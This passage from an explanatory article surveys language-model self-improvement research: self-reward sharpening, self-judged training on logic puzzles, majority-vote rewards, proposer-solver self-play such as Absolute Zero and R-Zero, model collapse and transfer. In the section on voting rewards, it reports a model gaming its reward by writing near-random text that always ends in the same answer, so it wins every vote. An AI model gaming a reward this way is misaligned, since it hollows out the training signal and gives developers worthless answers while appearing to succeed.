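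$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\ r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x;\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The simplest self-reward is the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer. A model can need training to produce the answer to which it already gives the highest probability, because it writes one token at a time and the most probable complete answer can begin with an improbable token. Calculating the probability of a finished answer is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible answers is NP-hard in the worst case. So even a judge that uses only the model's own probabilities may provide information that the generator can't easily use.

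If reinforcement learning maximises this reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the original model, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)/\beta}\ =\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model gives three possible answers with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. With $\beta=1$, training squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the most likely answer to 47%. With $\beta=0.1$, it rises to 92%. The formula produces the same increase whether or not that answer is correct.

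Sharpening therefore helps only where probable answers tend to be good. For Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, correct solutions to competition problems were noticeably more probable than wrong ones. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat the usual method of taking the most probable token at each step. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers also improved the models tested, so some of the benefit remains without the extra sampling.

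The theory also shows that sampling and fine-tuning will fail unless the original model gives the best answer a reasonable probability, a condition that Huang, Block and colleagues call coverage. If that probability is one in 1,000, a batch of 50 samples will contain the answer only about 5% of the time. They prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can succeed without coverage. But exploration only finds answers that the original model would rate highly, and these can still be wrong.

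### Where the gains stop

In *Mind the Gap*, the generation–verification gap on school word problems fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of self-training, about equally fast in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$, as also seen with RLVR. It may have fallen because the models rejected correct answers that they rarely gave. Some of the first round's improvement came from the two smaller models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from sharpening.

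Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to predict where the gains will stop. They write $U_s$ for the generator's (or solver's) uncertainty, which is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the answers it gives. $U_v$ is the same average over the answers it selects by its own judgment. They assume that the difference between them, $G = U_s - U_v$, drives all the improvement:

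$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG-b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG-b)$$

Here $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, because the generator improves faster than the verifier. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $dG/dt = -(\alpha-\beta)(kG-b)$. The gap therefore shrinks exponentially from its initial value $G_0$ to $b/k$, and the generator's uncertainty approaches

$$U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)$$

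Suppose the generator's uncertainty starts at 10 and the verifier's at 8, the generator improves four times as fast, and $b=0$. The gap is 2, so the generator's uncertainty falls to $10 - \tfrac{4}{3}\times 2 = 7.33$. The verifier reaches the same value, and the loop stops. If the verifier had started at 6, the limit would have been 4.67. A better verifier lets the generator improve more, but the starting conditions determine the limit in both cases. A developer could train for a few epochs, fit the curve and estimate whether further training is worthwhile.

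Exponential curves fitted Phi-4-mini's uncertainty well over ten epochs of self-training ($R^2$ above 0.9), while its accuracy on the competition problems it trained on rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. This is fairly weak support for the theory, because almost anything that levels off smoothly looks roughly exponential, and the researchers fitted completed runs instead of forecasting the end of a run from its beginning. The equations also describe uncertainty, which the training directly reduces, rather than correctness, so a model that became certain of wrong answers would fit the same curve.

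Sun and colleagues also mixed in some answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. This raised final accuracy on the competition problems by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for a small Llama model, but made little difference on easier problems. Adding the outside answers early rather than late also made little difference.

### Knights and knaves

A loop's verdicts on its own answers are easiest to assess when the true answers are known. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false, so Bob would be a knight. But his claim that they are both knights would then be false, and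 a knight can't lie. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, and each extra person doubles the number of possible combinations of knights and knaves.

The main experiments use Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, as both generator and verifier. The model writes eight solutions to each puzzle, then judges each solution 16 times using a different prompt. This prompt tells it to check the logic, look for missed cases and finish with a fixed line that declares the solution correct or incorrect. With a threshold of 0.6, a solution counts as good if at least 10 of the 16 verdicts are favourable and as bad if at most 6 are. The researchers discard the rest. The only outside input to the loop is a fixed set of puzzles, supplied without solutions.

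Each training example pairs a good solution $y_w$ with a bad one $y_l$ for the same puzzle $x$. The training method, Direct Preference Optimization, reduces

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model stays to the copy. The loss falls when the good solution gains probability relative to the bad one. For comparison, the researchers also trained models with oracle supervision, in which the true solutions decide which answers are good.

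The first round always used puzzles with two or three people. In the curriculum runs, the second round used puzzles with four or five. The tests used puzzles with up to eight people. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in a single attempt.

| Training of Gemma 3 4B | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One self-judged round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
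| Three self-judged rounds, same puzzles | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Two self-judged rounds, curriculum | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| One oracle round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| Two oracle rounds, curriculum | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |
| Self-judged round, then oracle round, curriculum | 80.8 | 60.9 | 29.8 | 53.3 |

The self-judged loop works to some extent, and its gains extend to harder puzzles. One round on puzzles with at most three people raised the success rate on puzzles with six to eight people from 10.3% to 17.5%. With the curriculum, the rate reached 20.6%, double the original rate but still slightly below the result of a single oracle round on only the small puzzles.

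Qi and colleagues report a persistent gap of 8 to 13 points between training on a model's own verdicts and training on true verdicts from an oracle. Both figures use two rounds of oracle training, so the larger one overstates the gap by comparing them with a single round of self-judging. When the number of rounds is equal, the gap is 5.9 points after one round and grows to 8.5 after two.

If anything, these figures overstate how well self-judging works, because they are the best results from four thresholds, while the oracle has no threshold to choose. In the third round on the same puzzles, three of the four thresholds gave a worse result than the second round's best model, which had scored 43.3%. The fourth gave 44.1%, a gain that could easily be luck.

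Oracle verdicts were most useful in the last round. A self-judged round followed by an oracle round reached 53.3%, the same as two oracle rounds. The opposite order reached 48.0% at best, only 1.4 points above the oracle round alone. A developer with few checked answers might therefore benefit from training the model on its own verdicts first, though one model on one type of puzzle is weak evidence for a general rule.

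The verifier was poor at first. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, it accepted 52% of the right ones and 42% of the wrong ones, a difference that could be chance. After one round of training it accepted 62% and 18%, so learning to solve the puzzles also made the model a better judge. Surprisingly, nearly random verdicts led to this improvement. The researchers don't report a run with random verdicts, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the judgments.

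The wording of the prompt may also have made the verifier less accurate, which could explain some of the remaining gap to the oracle. In a test on 60 puzzles, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma judged 68% of solutions correctly with the prompt written for knights and knaves, and 90% with a general prompt.

### Sharpening or luck?

Three rounds of self-judged training raised pass@1 from 31.0% to 44.1%, but pass@32 only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Qi and colleagues take this as support for the sharpening account. But a puzzle with $n$ people has only $2^n$ possible answers, so random guessing would solve about 60% of the test puzzles at least once in 32 attempts. Much of the 78% may be luck, which would hide any real change in what the model can solve. Guessing is less of a problem on MATH-500, where three rounds raised pass@1 from 75.8% to 78.3% and left pass@32 at about 94%, although a score that high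 leaves little room for improvement.

### Larger models and written feedback

In a variant of the loop, the verifier acts as a critic and explains what is wrong with a solution. The generator then revises it up to four times, and each training pair consists of a rejected draft and the accepted revision that followed it. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 42.2% accuracy with this method, slightly more than with one round of plain verdicts. In a sample of 100 solutions, one revision corrected 27 wrong ones and made 12 right ones wrong. With the 1-billion-parameter model, revision spoiled nearly as many solutions as it corrected and left accuracy at 7.8%.

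The version with 12 billion parameters did much better. It rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with revision, compared with 53.6% for an oracle round, and it matched the oracle on puzzles with six to eight people. This is the best evidence in the study that a model's own judgment can replace an answer key. But the oracle added only 6.1 points to this model, against 15.6 for the smaller one, so there was a much smaller gap to close. The smaller model's gap also grew in the second round, and the study gives no two-round oracle result for the larger model.

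Results from another model family are less encouraging. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 17.3% to 19.4% using its own verdicts, with or without revision, while one round with oracle verdicts took it to 30.6%. Its own verdicts therefore produced about 16% of the oracle's one-round gain, compared with about 60% for Gemma 3 4B.

Gains on ordinary mathematics were small too. After training on 20,000 problems from OpenThoughts3, a public collection, Gemma 3 4B gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on word problems with tables, and lost 0.2 on school word problems. Doubling the training data helped little further. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model can't reliably judge answers to open-ended problems. They couldn't run an oracle for comparison because many of these problems have no checkable answer. Poor judgment may not be the whole explanation. In a separate check, the model correctly judged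 81–89% of solutions to competition problems. It was far less accurate at judging solutions to the logic puzzles, yet it gained more on those from training.

### Voting instead of judging

A model can also supply its own reward without explicitly judging any answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers each problem 32 times. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common of the 32, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the model this way on three sets of problems, without the correct answers, and tested it on other contest problems.

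On two of the sets, voting did about as well as training with the true answers, and accuracy roughly doubled. On the third, a collection of 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, accuracy rose just as fast at first and peaked after 400 to 600 steps. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward jumped, because the model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question, and that answer won every vote.

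*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. If the right answer to a problem has a probability of 30% and a wrong answer has 35%, enough training will eliminate the right one. If training on one problem never affected another, the model would end up solving exactly those problems where the right answer was the most likely at the start. The collapse on DAPO was much worse than that, because the model can learn to always give the same answer, which is rewarded on every problem.

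The researchers found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. They could stop training in time by checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of DAPO. They could also take the votes once from the original model and use them as fixed labels, which made training stable and gave about the same performance. If the model's changing votes added so little, most of the benefit must have come from what it could already do before training. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, even when the researchers used agreement among the model's answers to decide which were easy. That fits the arithmetic of the imperfect verifier, since the most common answer is more likely to be right on an easy problem.

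Some of the early doubling may have had little to do with the votes, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved when trained with random rewards.

Later methods aim to detect the problem sooner. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), TTRL-Guard monitors whether right answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes over. The reward still depends on the model's own answers, so such safeguards can reduce the bias but can't guarantee correctness. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) describes when training without labels works as a still unsettled question.

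## Models that also set their own problems

Majority voting removes the need for an answer key, but someone still has to supply the problems. A fixed set of problems also becomes less useful as the generator improves, because GRPO gets no training signal from a problem that the generator always gets right. Several research groups therefore have the model write its own problems, at a difficulty that rises with its ability. This adds another role to the loop, the proposer, which writes problems for the generator to solve.

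### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model act as both proposer and generator, with a Python interpreter as the verifier. Every task involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the proposer writes a program that returns the second-largest number in a list, and suggests the input [4, 9, 2]. The interpreter runs the program and gets 4. The system can turn this into three kinds of task:

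- In deduction, the generator sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that fits. Any such input counts, so [4, 5] would be correct.
- In induction, it sees a short description and half of a set of input–output pairs, and writes a program that must also get the hidden half right.

A task enters training only if the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output twice. The proposer's reward depends on $s$, the share of attempts in which the generator solves the task:

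$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer earns 0.875 if the generator succeeds in one of eight attempts, 0.125 if it succeeds in seven, and nothing if it succeeds in all or none. So the reward is highest for the hardest tasks that the generator can still sometimes solve.

The name refers to the absence of human-written problems. The model started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. But Python supplies the correct answers and the verdicts, so the loop is not closed.

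The table compares the best 7-billion-parameter version with other models of the same size. Scores are average percentages over three code and six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Human problems in the final training | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before self-play | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's general assistant | not stated | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
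| CodeR1, trained on code | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on mathematics | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their model beats others trained on tens of thousands of human problems. It does so on the overall average, but three of the four models trained on mathematics did better at mathematics. The 15-point gain in mathematics is also less impressive than it looks, since Alibaba's general assistant already scored 37.0. Self-play mostly raised a coding model with weak mathematics to about the level that conventional training reaches, though it's still remarkable that it did so without any human problems.

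The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human problems.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B made about four-fifths of its gain without being rewarded for writing good problems. It scored 39.8 overall before training, 45.4 when trained only to solve tasks and prompted to propose them, and 46.8 when trained in both roles.

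### R-Zero

R-Zero does without the interpreter. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start from two copies of a base model and train them in turn, one to write mathematics problems and the other to solve them. The generator answers each question ten times, and the most common answer serves as the label. If $p$ is the share of answers that agree with it, the proposer's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

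At $p=0.5$ the reward is 1, and at $p=0.9$ it is only 0.2. The researchers justify this by the variance of the generator's reward, $p(1-p)$, which is a lower bound on how much the generator still has to learn. The variance is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.09 at $p=0.9$.

With this reward alone, the proposer could earn the maximum by repeating one good question. R-Zero therefore groups the questions in a batch by shared wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group. If a quarter of the questions are near-copies, each loses 0.25. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the generator trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agree.

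The formula measures agreement rather than difficulty, so an ambiguous question that splits the generator's answers earns the same reward as a good hard one. The filter also removes questions with nine or ten matching answers, whose labels are the most likely to be right. R-Zero therefore trains on the questions that provide the strongest learning signal but have the least reliable labels.

R-Zero works well at first. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks had risen from 42.6% to 49.9%, compared with 46.4% for Absolute Zero on the same model. (The gain is given as 6.49 points in the abstract, but 7.4 is implied by the results table.) Training the same model on human-labelled problems gave an average of about 50.6%, so the self-made problems were nearly as good. Training with R-Zero and then on the labelled problems beat training on the labelled problems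 alone by 2.35 points.

The 4-billion-parameter model reached 45.0% with questions from an untrained proposer. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.6% at baseline, 52.1% with an untrained proposer and 53.7% with the full method. About two-thirds of the larger model's gain therefore came from voting on questions it could already write. Two models derived from Llama 3.1 gained only two to three points. Since earlier Qwen models improved even on random rewards, a run with random labels would have been a useful comparison.

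### What longer runs show

These results come from the third round, when the 4-billion-parameter model peaked. In a version of the experiment with a fourth round, its average score fell from 49.1% to 46.5%, still well above the untrained model's. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. Larger models peaked later, but every size Huang and colleagues tested eventually declined.

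The researchers conclude that label errors can't be the main cause of the decline. Labels did get worse as the questions got harder, with the share of majority answers that GPT-4o marked correct falling from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. In a separate check with Gemini, the share fell from 71% to 49% over the same rounds, and to 42% in the fourth. But the smallest model began to decline after a round in which 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% of its labels were. The researchers suspect that the model loses diversity by training on its own output.

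Using one model to both set and solve problems worsened the results. Performance peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of the model's labels were right. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but its interpreter prevents the proposer from passing on its own mistakes as correct answers.

Wang and colleagues ran six methods on Qwen3-4B-Base for longer, 15 rounds each. The table gives accuracy on competition problems, in per cent.

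| Method | Best round | Accuracy at best | Accuracy after round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 4 | 43.0 | 28.9 |
| STaR | 9 | 45.4 | 36.4 |
| SPIN | 7 | 47.6 | 37.4 |
| Absolute Zero | 9 | 48.3 | 41.6 |
| R-Zero | 9 | 48.7 | 44.3 |
| R-Diverse | 8 | 49.9 | 45.5 |

(SPIN trains a model to prefer reference answers over its own earlier answers, and R-Diverse is a variant of R-Zero designed to keep the questions varied.) In the same paper's main results, the untrained model scores 68% on a MATH benchmark, so the scores in this table must come from a stricter test. The table shows how each run changed, but not how much it improved on the untrained model.

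The well-known peak at round 4 comes from the bare loop, which Wang and colleagues call R-Zero in their opening analysis but later describe as a simple loop they built themselves. Their run of R-Zero itself peaked at round 9 and then lost 4.4 points, a much milder decline than the bare loop's. It also peaked later than in the original R-Zero experiments, but the two studies train for different amounts in each round, so the round numbers aren't directly comparable.

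The bare loop declined more than any other method, even though it checked answers against the true ones, presumably using the labelled MATH collection. Between rounds 4 and 15, its pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions among eight attempts fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Sharpening usually raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k, but here both fell.

### Model collapse

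A model that trains repeatedly on its own output tends to lose rare material first. Researchers call this model collapse, a term that became widely known through a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. Suppose 1% of a model's solutions use an unusual method, and each generation trains on 200 solutions from the one before. The chance that none of the 200 uses the method is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$$

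If that happens, and the next model copies its training data exactly, the method is lost permanently. Other rare methods disappear in later generations, even if every solution in the data is correct. Common sampling settings speed up this loss by excluding the least probable tokens.

A verifier keeps wrong answers out of the training data, so errors don't build up across generations, but it can't restore a method that the generator has stopped using. This would explain why the bare loop declined despite correct verdicts. A reward that favours unusual correct solutions might slow the loss of methods, if the generator still occasionally produces them.

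Retaining human data is a more direct remedy. If every generation also trains on the original solutions, and some of these use the unusual method, that method stays in the data. Wang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that mixing in real data, or adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it, can stabilise training. Keeping old data preserves what the model could already learn from it, but further improvement has to come from another source.

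### An early warning

Wang and colleagues also look for a sign of decline that appears before accuracy falls. After each round, they train a fresh copy of a small language model on the questions and answers from that round. They then measure how badly it predicts the text of the next round:

$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

Here $D_t$ is the data from round $t$, and $\bar\ell$ is the small model's average prediction error per token after training on $D_{t-1}$. If the error is 1.0 on the previous round and 1.4 on the new one, then $C_t$ is 0.4, and the new round contains patterns that the previous one lacked. If both errors are 1.0, then $C_t$ is 0, and the loop is repeating itself.

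The alarm goes off when $C_t$ drops below a tenth of its first-round value. In all six runs this happened between one and four rounds before accuracy peaked. A developer who stopped after two rounds in a row below that threshold would have averaged 46.3% accuracy, compared with 39.0% after round 15 and 47.2% with perfect hindsight. Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems stopped rising gave 47.0%, but unlike the alarm, that method needs correct answers.

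The measure can't distinguish useful novelty from noise. If the small model fits the old round perfectly, $C_t$ equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy, and a batch of garbled questions would increase both. A low value is therefore a good reason to stop the loop, but a high one is weak evidence that continuing will help. The alarm also came two rounds late when the loop switched from mathematics to code, a delay the researchers fixed by retraining the small model on code.

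### Learnable information

Liu and colleagues try to separate structure from noise. They argue that self-play progresses only while its data contain more learnable information each round. Their measure of this is Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity, the structure that a model of limited size and computing time can pick up and reuse. For data $X$, one looks for the model $P$, within those limits, that minimises

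$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the shortest description of the model, and the second is what the model still fails to predict. The learnable information is the first term for the best model. A record of coin flips has almost none, because no model can predict the flips better than chance. A sentence copied a thousand times also has very little, because a tiny model captures it. A varied set of worked solutions has much more.

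In practice, they estimate it by comparing how surprising each piece of text is when the model first sees it and after training. Coin flips stay equally surprising, so they add nothing to the total. The copied sentence stops being surprising almost at once, while the worked solutions take longer and add more.

Their two experiments use the three kinds of coding task from Absolute Zero. In the first, different models wrote the tasks and models of several sizes learned from them. Tasks from stronger proposers contained more learnable information, and induction tasks contained far more than the other two kinds. As the learning model grew, the amount of learnable information rose and then fell, which the researchers attribute to larger models memorising the data instead of finding patterns in it. In the second experiment, they ran self-play for several rounds. Learnable information fluctuated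 instead of growing, the generator got worse, and the proposer's problems became repetitive.

This fits Liu and colleagues' argument but doesn't establish it. They saw one type of loop fail to increase learnable information and also fail to improve, so one could have caused the other, or both could have come from the proposer's collapse. A proper test would deliberately increase learnable information and check whether improvement lasted longer. Liu and colleagues call the experiments diagnostic and acknowledge their limits. Their measure of learnable information is new and not widely validated, some learnable patterns are useless for the task, and their method for keeping the proposer and verifier level with the generator works only where answers are easy to check.

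### Can a closed loop keep improving?

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind makes the optimistic case. He argues that a closed system can in principle master any ability if its feedback is informative and matches what people want, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and computing power. He calls the process Socratic learning when the system's inputs and outputs are both language, so it can learn from its own output.

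R-Zero has trouble with each of the three conditions. Its feedback gets worse as the problems get harder, because the majority answer is wrong more often. Coverage seems to be a separate problem, since the bare loop narrowed to fewer solutions even with correct verdicts. Scale helps, but so far it has only postponed the decline. These results don't refute Schaul, whose claim depends on the conditions being met, but they do mean that feedback and coverage are the hard part and that a bigger model won't automatically provide them.

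The main objection is Li and colleagues' theorem that a closed loop can't add to the model's information about a task. Wang and colleagues prove much the same result. The theorem is consistent with R-Zero's early gains, but it can't explain the later decline. Under the theorem, the information could stay constant forever, so something else, such as model collapse, must be destroying it.

Liu and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that some problems are easier to make than to solve. A model can multiply 89 by 97 and then set itself the problem of factoring 8,633. The multiplication supplies a reliable label, even though the model might not be able to solve the problem directly. The exercise contains nothing new in the classical sense, but practising it could make the model better at factoring. Strozzi's string puzzles use the same method. It fails when the reverse problem is too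 hard, as with factoring the enormous numbers that cryptographers use, because the model then can't distinguish the answers from noise.

Computation can thus make implicit knowledge usable, but it can't supply missing facts. Anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic can work out the factors of 8,633. A model that hasn't read the cure for one of the diseases Davidson and colleagues invented can't work it out by questioning itself, because the cure doesn't follow from other facts. Most practical subjects, including medicine and chemistry, involve both facts that can be worked out and facts that can't. A closed loop might improve a model's reasoning about known drugs, but the model would need an experiment, or a report of one, to learn what a new drug does.

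### Bringing in outside material

When a closed loop stops improving the model, the obvious remedy is to add outside data. After their alarm had stopped the loop, Wang and colleagues added questions from public mathematics collections, without the answers, and had the model write and check its own. They chose questions that were new to the loop and resembled those the model had been getting wrong. This raised the average across seven mathematics benchmarks by another 2.1 points, from 53.6% to 55.7%, so even questions without answers can be useful outside information.

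*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead adds human examples to R-Zero's loop from the start. The proposer sees a few of them before it writes a question, and the generator trains on both human and synthetic problems of medium difficulty. One of the paper's baselines is SPICE, in which the proposer draws its questions and answers from a large collection of documents. Because the generator lacks the information in these documents, the labels should be more reliable than those chosen by a vote. Liu and colleagues object that with a fixed collection, self-play eventually becomes ordinary training on that collection. They would rather have the system look for new material that matches its current weaknesses.

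*Dr. Zero* (2026) comes closer to this. It trains agents that answer questions by searching. As the generator improves, the proposer gets a higher reward for questions that require longer chains of reasoning. The method uses no human-written questions or answers, but the search results bring in outside facts. According to Liu and colleagues, its performance still peaked early and then declined. Access to new facts is evidently not enough if the proposer doesn't turn them into problems the generator can learn from.

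G-Zero, which three of R-Zero's researchers published with others in May 2026, goes in the opposite direction by extending self-play to open-ended writing without a verifier. Voting on a final answer makes no sense for such tasks. J-Zero (2026) keeps a judge, which evolves together with the proposer and the generator. Both designs handle tasks that R-Zero can't, but they lose the modest protection that a checkable answer provides. Wang and colleagues' 15-round comparison doesn't include G-Zero, J-Zero or SPICE, so it can't show whether any of them would avoid the decline.

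## Transfer from checkable tasks to unfamiliar ones

A loop without a reliable verdict can drift, as R-Zero did in its later rounds. To improve a model at tasks that no program can check, developers can instead train it on tasks that a program can check and hope the skills transfer. The cleanest evidence on whether they do comes from small models that researchers trained on one kind of task and tested on others.

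### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 public models whose developers had tuned them for reasoning. They sorted 12 benchmarks into three groups: mathematics, other kinds of reasoning (such as science questions, programming and planning), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage. For each group $g$, they averaged the relative gain over the untuned model and divided it by the gain in mathematics:

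$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{model}}-R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

Here $B_g$ is the set of benchmarks in the group and $R_b$ is the score on benchmark $b$. If training raises mathematics scores by 50% on average and the other reasoning scores by 10%, the transferability index is 20. A negative index means the model got worse on that group.

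Most models that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains. Models trained with reinforcement learning had consistently higher indices than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. But public models also differ in size and training data, so Huan and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy with GRPO against an answer key, and the other two to imitate correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, which wrote one set with its long reasoning mode on and the other with it off. The table gives the scores in per cent.

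| Test | Before | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
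| Little reasoning, average of four | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved the model at everything in the table, including programming, where both kinds of imitation lowered its scores. The index summarises this result poorly. For other reasoning, the paper reports 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for imitation with long reasoning, but applying its formula to its own scores gives about 84 and 86. Almost all of both figures comes from the planning benchmark, where the base model scored so low that any competent score is a gain of several hundred per cent. Without that benchmark, the index is about 15 for reinforcement learning and slightly below zero for imitation with long reasoning.

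The planning gain probably has little to do with mathematics, because the copy that imitated solutions without long reasoning barely improved at mathematics but improved the most at planning. A more likely explanation is that the base model often failed to answer in the expected format, and that any of the three kinds of training fixed this.

The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is clearest on tasks that need little reasoning. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning again comes from one benchmark, where accuracy on questions about a passage rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Instruction following barely changed, from 69.2% to 70.0%. The safer conclusion is that reinforcement learning on mathematics left these abilities intact, while imitation badly damaged them.

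Huan and colleagues explain this by how much each method changes the model. Reinforcement learning changed token probabilities less than imitation did, and it most affected logical words such as "But" and "So". It also shifted the model's internal representations less on mathematics, by 8.5 on their scale against 19.2 for imitation with long reasoning. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the two shifts were almost equal (36.9 and 38.2), although one model had improved and the other had got much worse. The size of the internal shift therefore doesn't explain the difference in performance on these tasks, where that difference is largest.

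The comparison also changes both the training method and the source of the answers. The model trained with reinforcement learning learned from its own answers, while the other two learned from another model's. A loop such as STaR is a third case, because it fine-tunes a model mostly on its own accepted answers. If the damage comes from imitating another model's text, such a loop might avoid it.

### Self-play on simple games

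Mathematics and science exams have much in common, so some transfer between them is unsurprising. Simple games are less similar to either. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a miniature version of poker) and a negotiation game, without any mathematics problems. One model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The rules determined the result, and the winner got a reward of 1 and the loser −1.

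Some roles are easier to win from than others, so training subtracts the average reward $b_{G,p}$ for that game $G$ and that player $p$:

$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

If the first player earns 0.4 on average, a win for that player counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. For the second player, a win counts as 1.4 and a loss as −0.6. Without this correction, the models soon stopped reasoning and wrote only their moves.

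The researchers compared self-play with supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by Qwen3-32B. The table gives the average percentage score on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics.

| Model | Before | Imitating expert games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
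| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A ten-point gain in mathematics and science from three children's games is remarkable, but the large gains are all in base models. The last two models in the table had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may therefore be teaching base models mostly what ordinary training would have taught them, such as setting out their reasoning and finishing with a usable answer.

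The game results support the same conclusion. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses, while a program that moved at random won 24.5%. The base model probably did worse than random play because it made many illegal moves. After training on noughts and crosses alone, its win rate at Pig, a dice game it had never practised, rose from 0.2% to 97.6%, the same rate the instruction-tuned version achieved without any self-play. It seems unlikely that noughts and crosses taught the model about dice.

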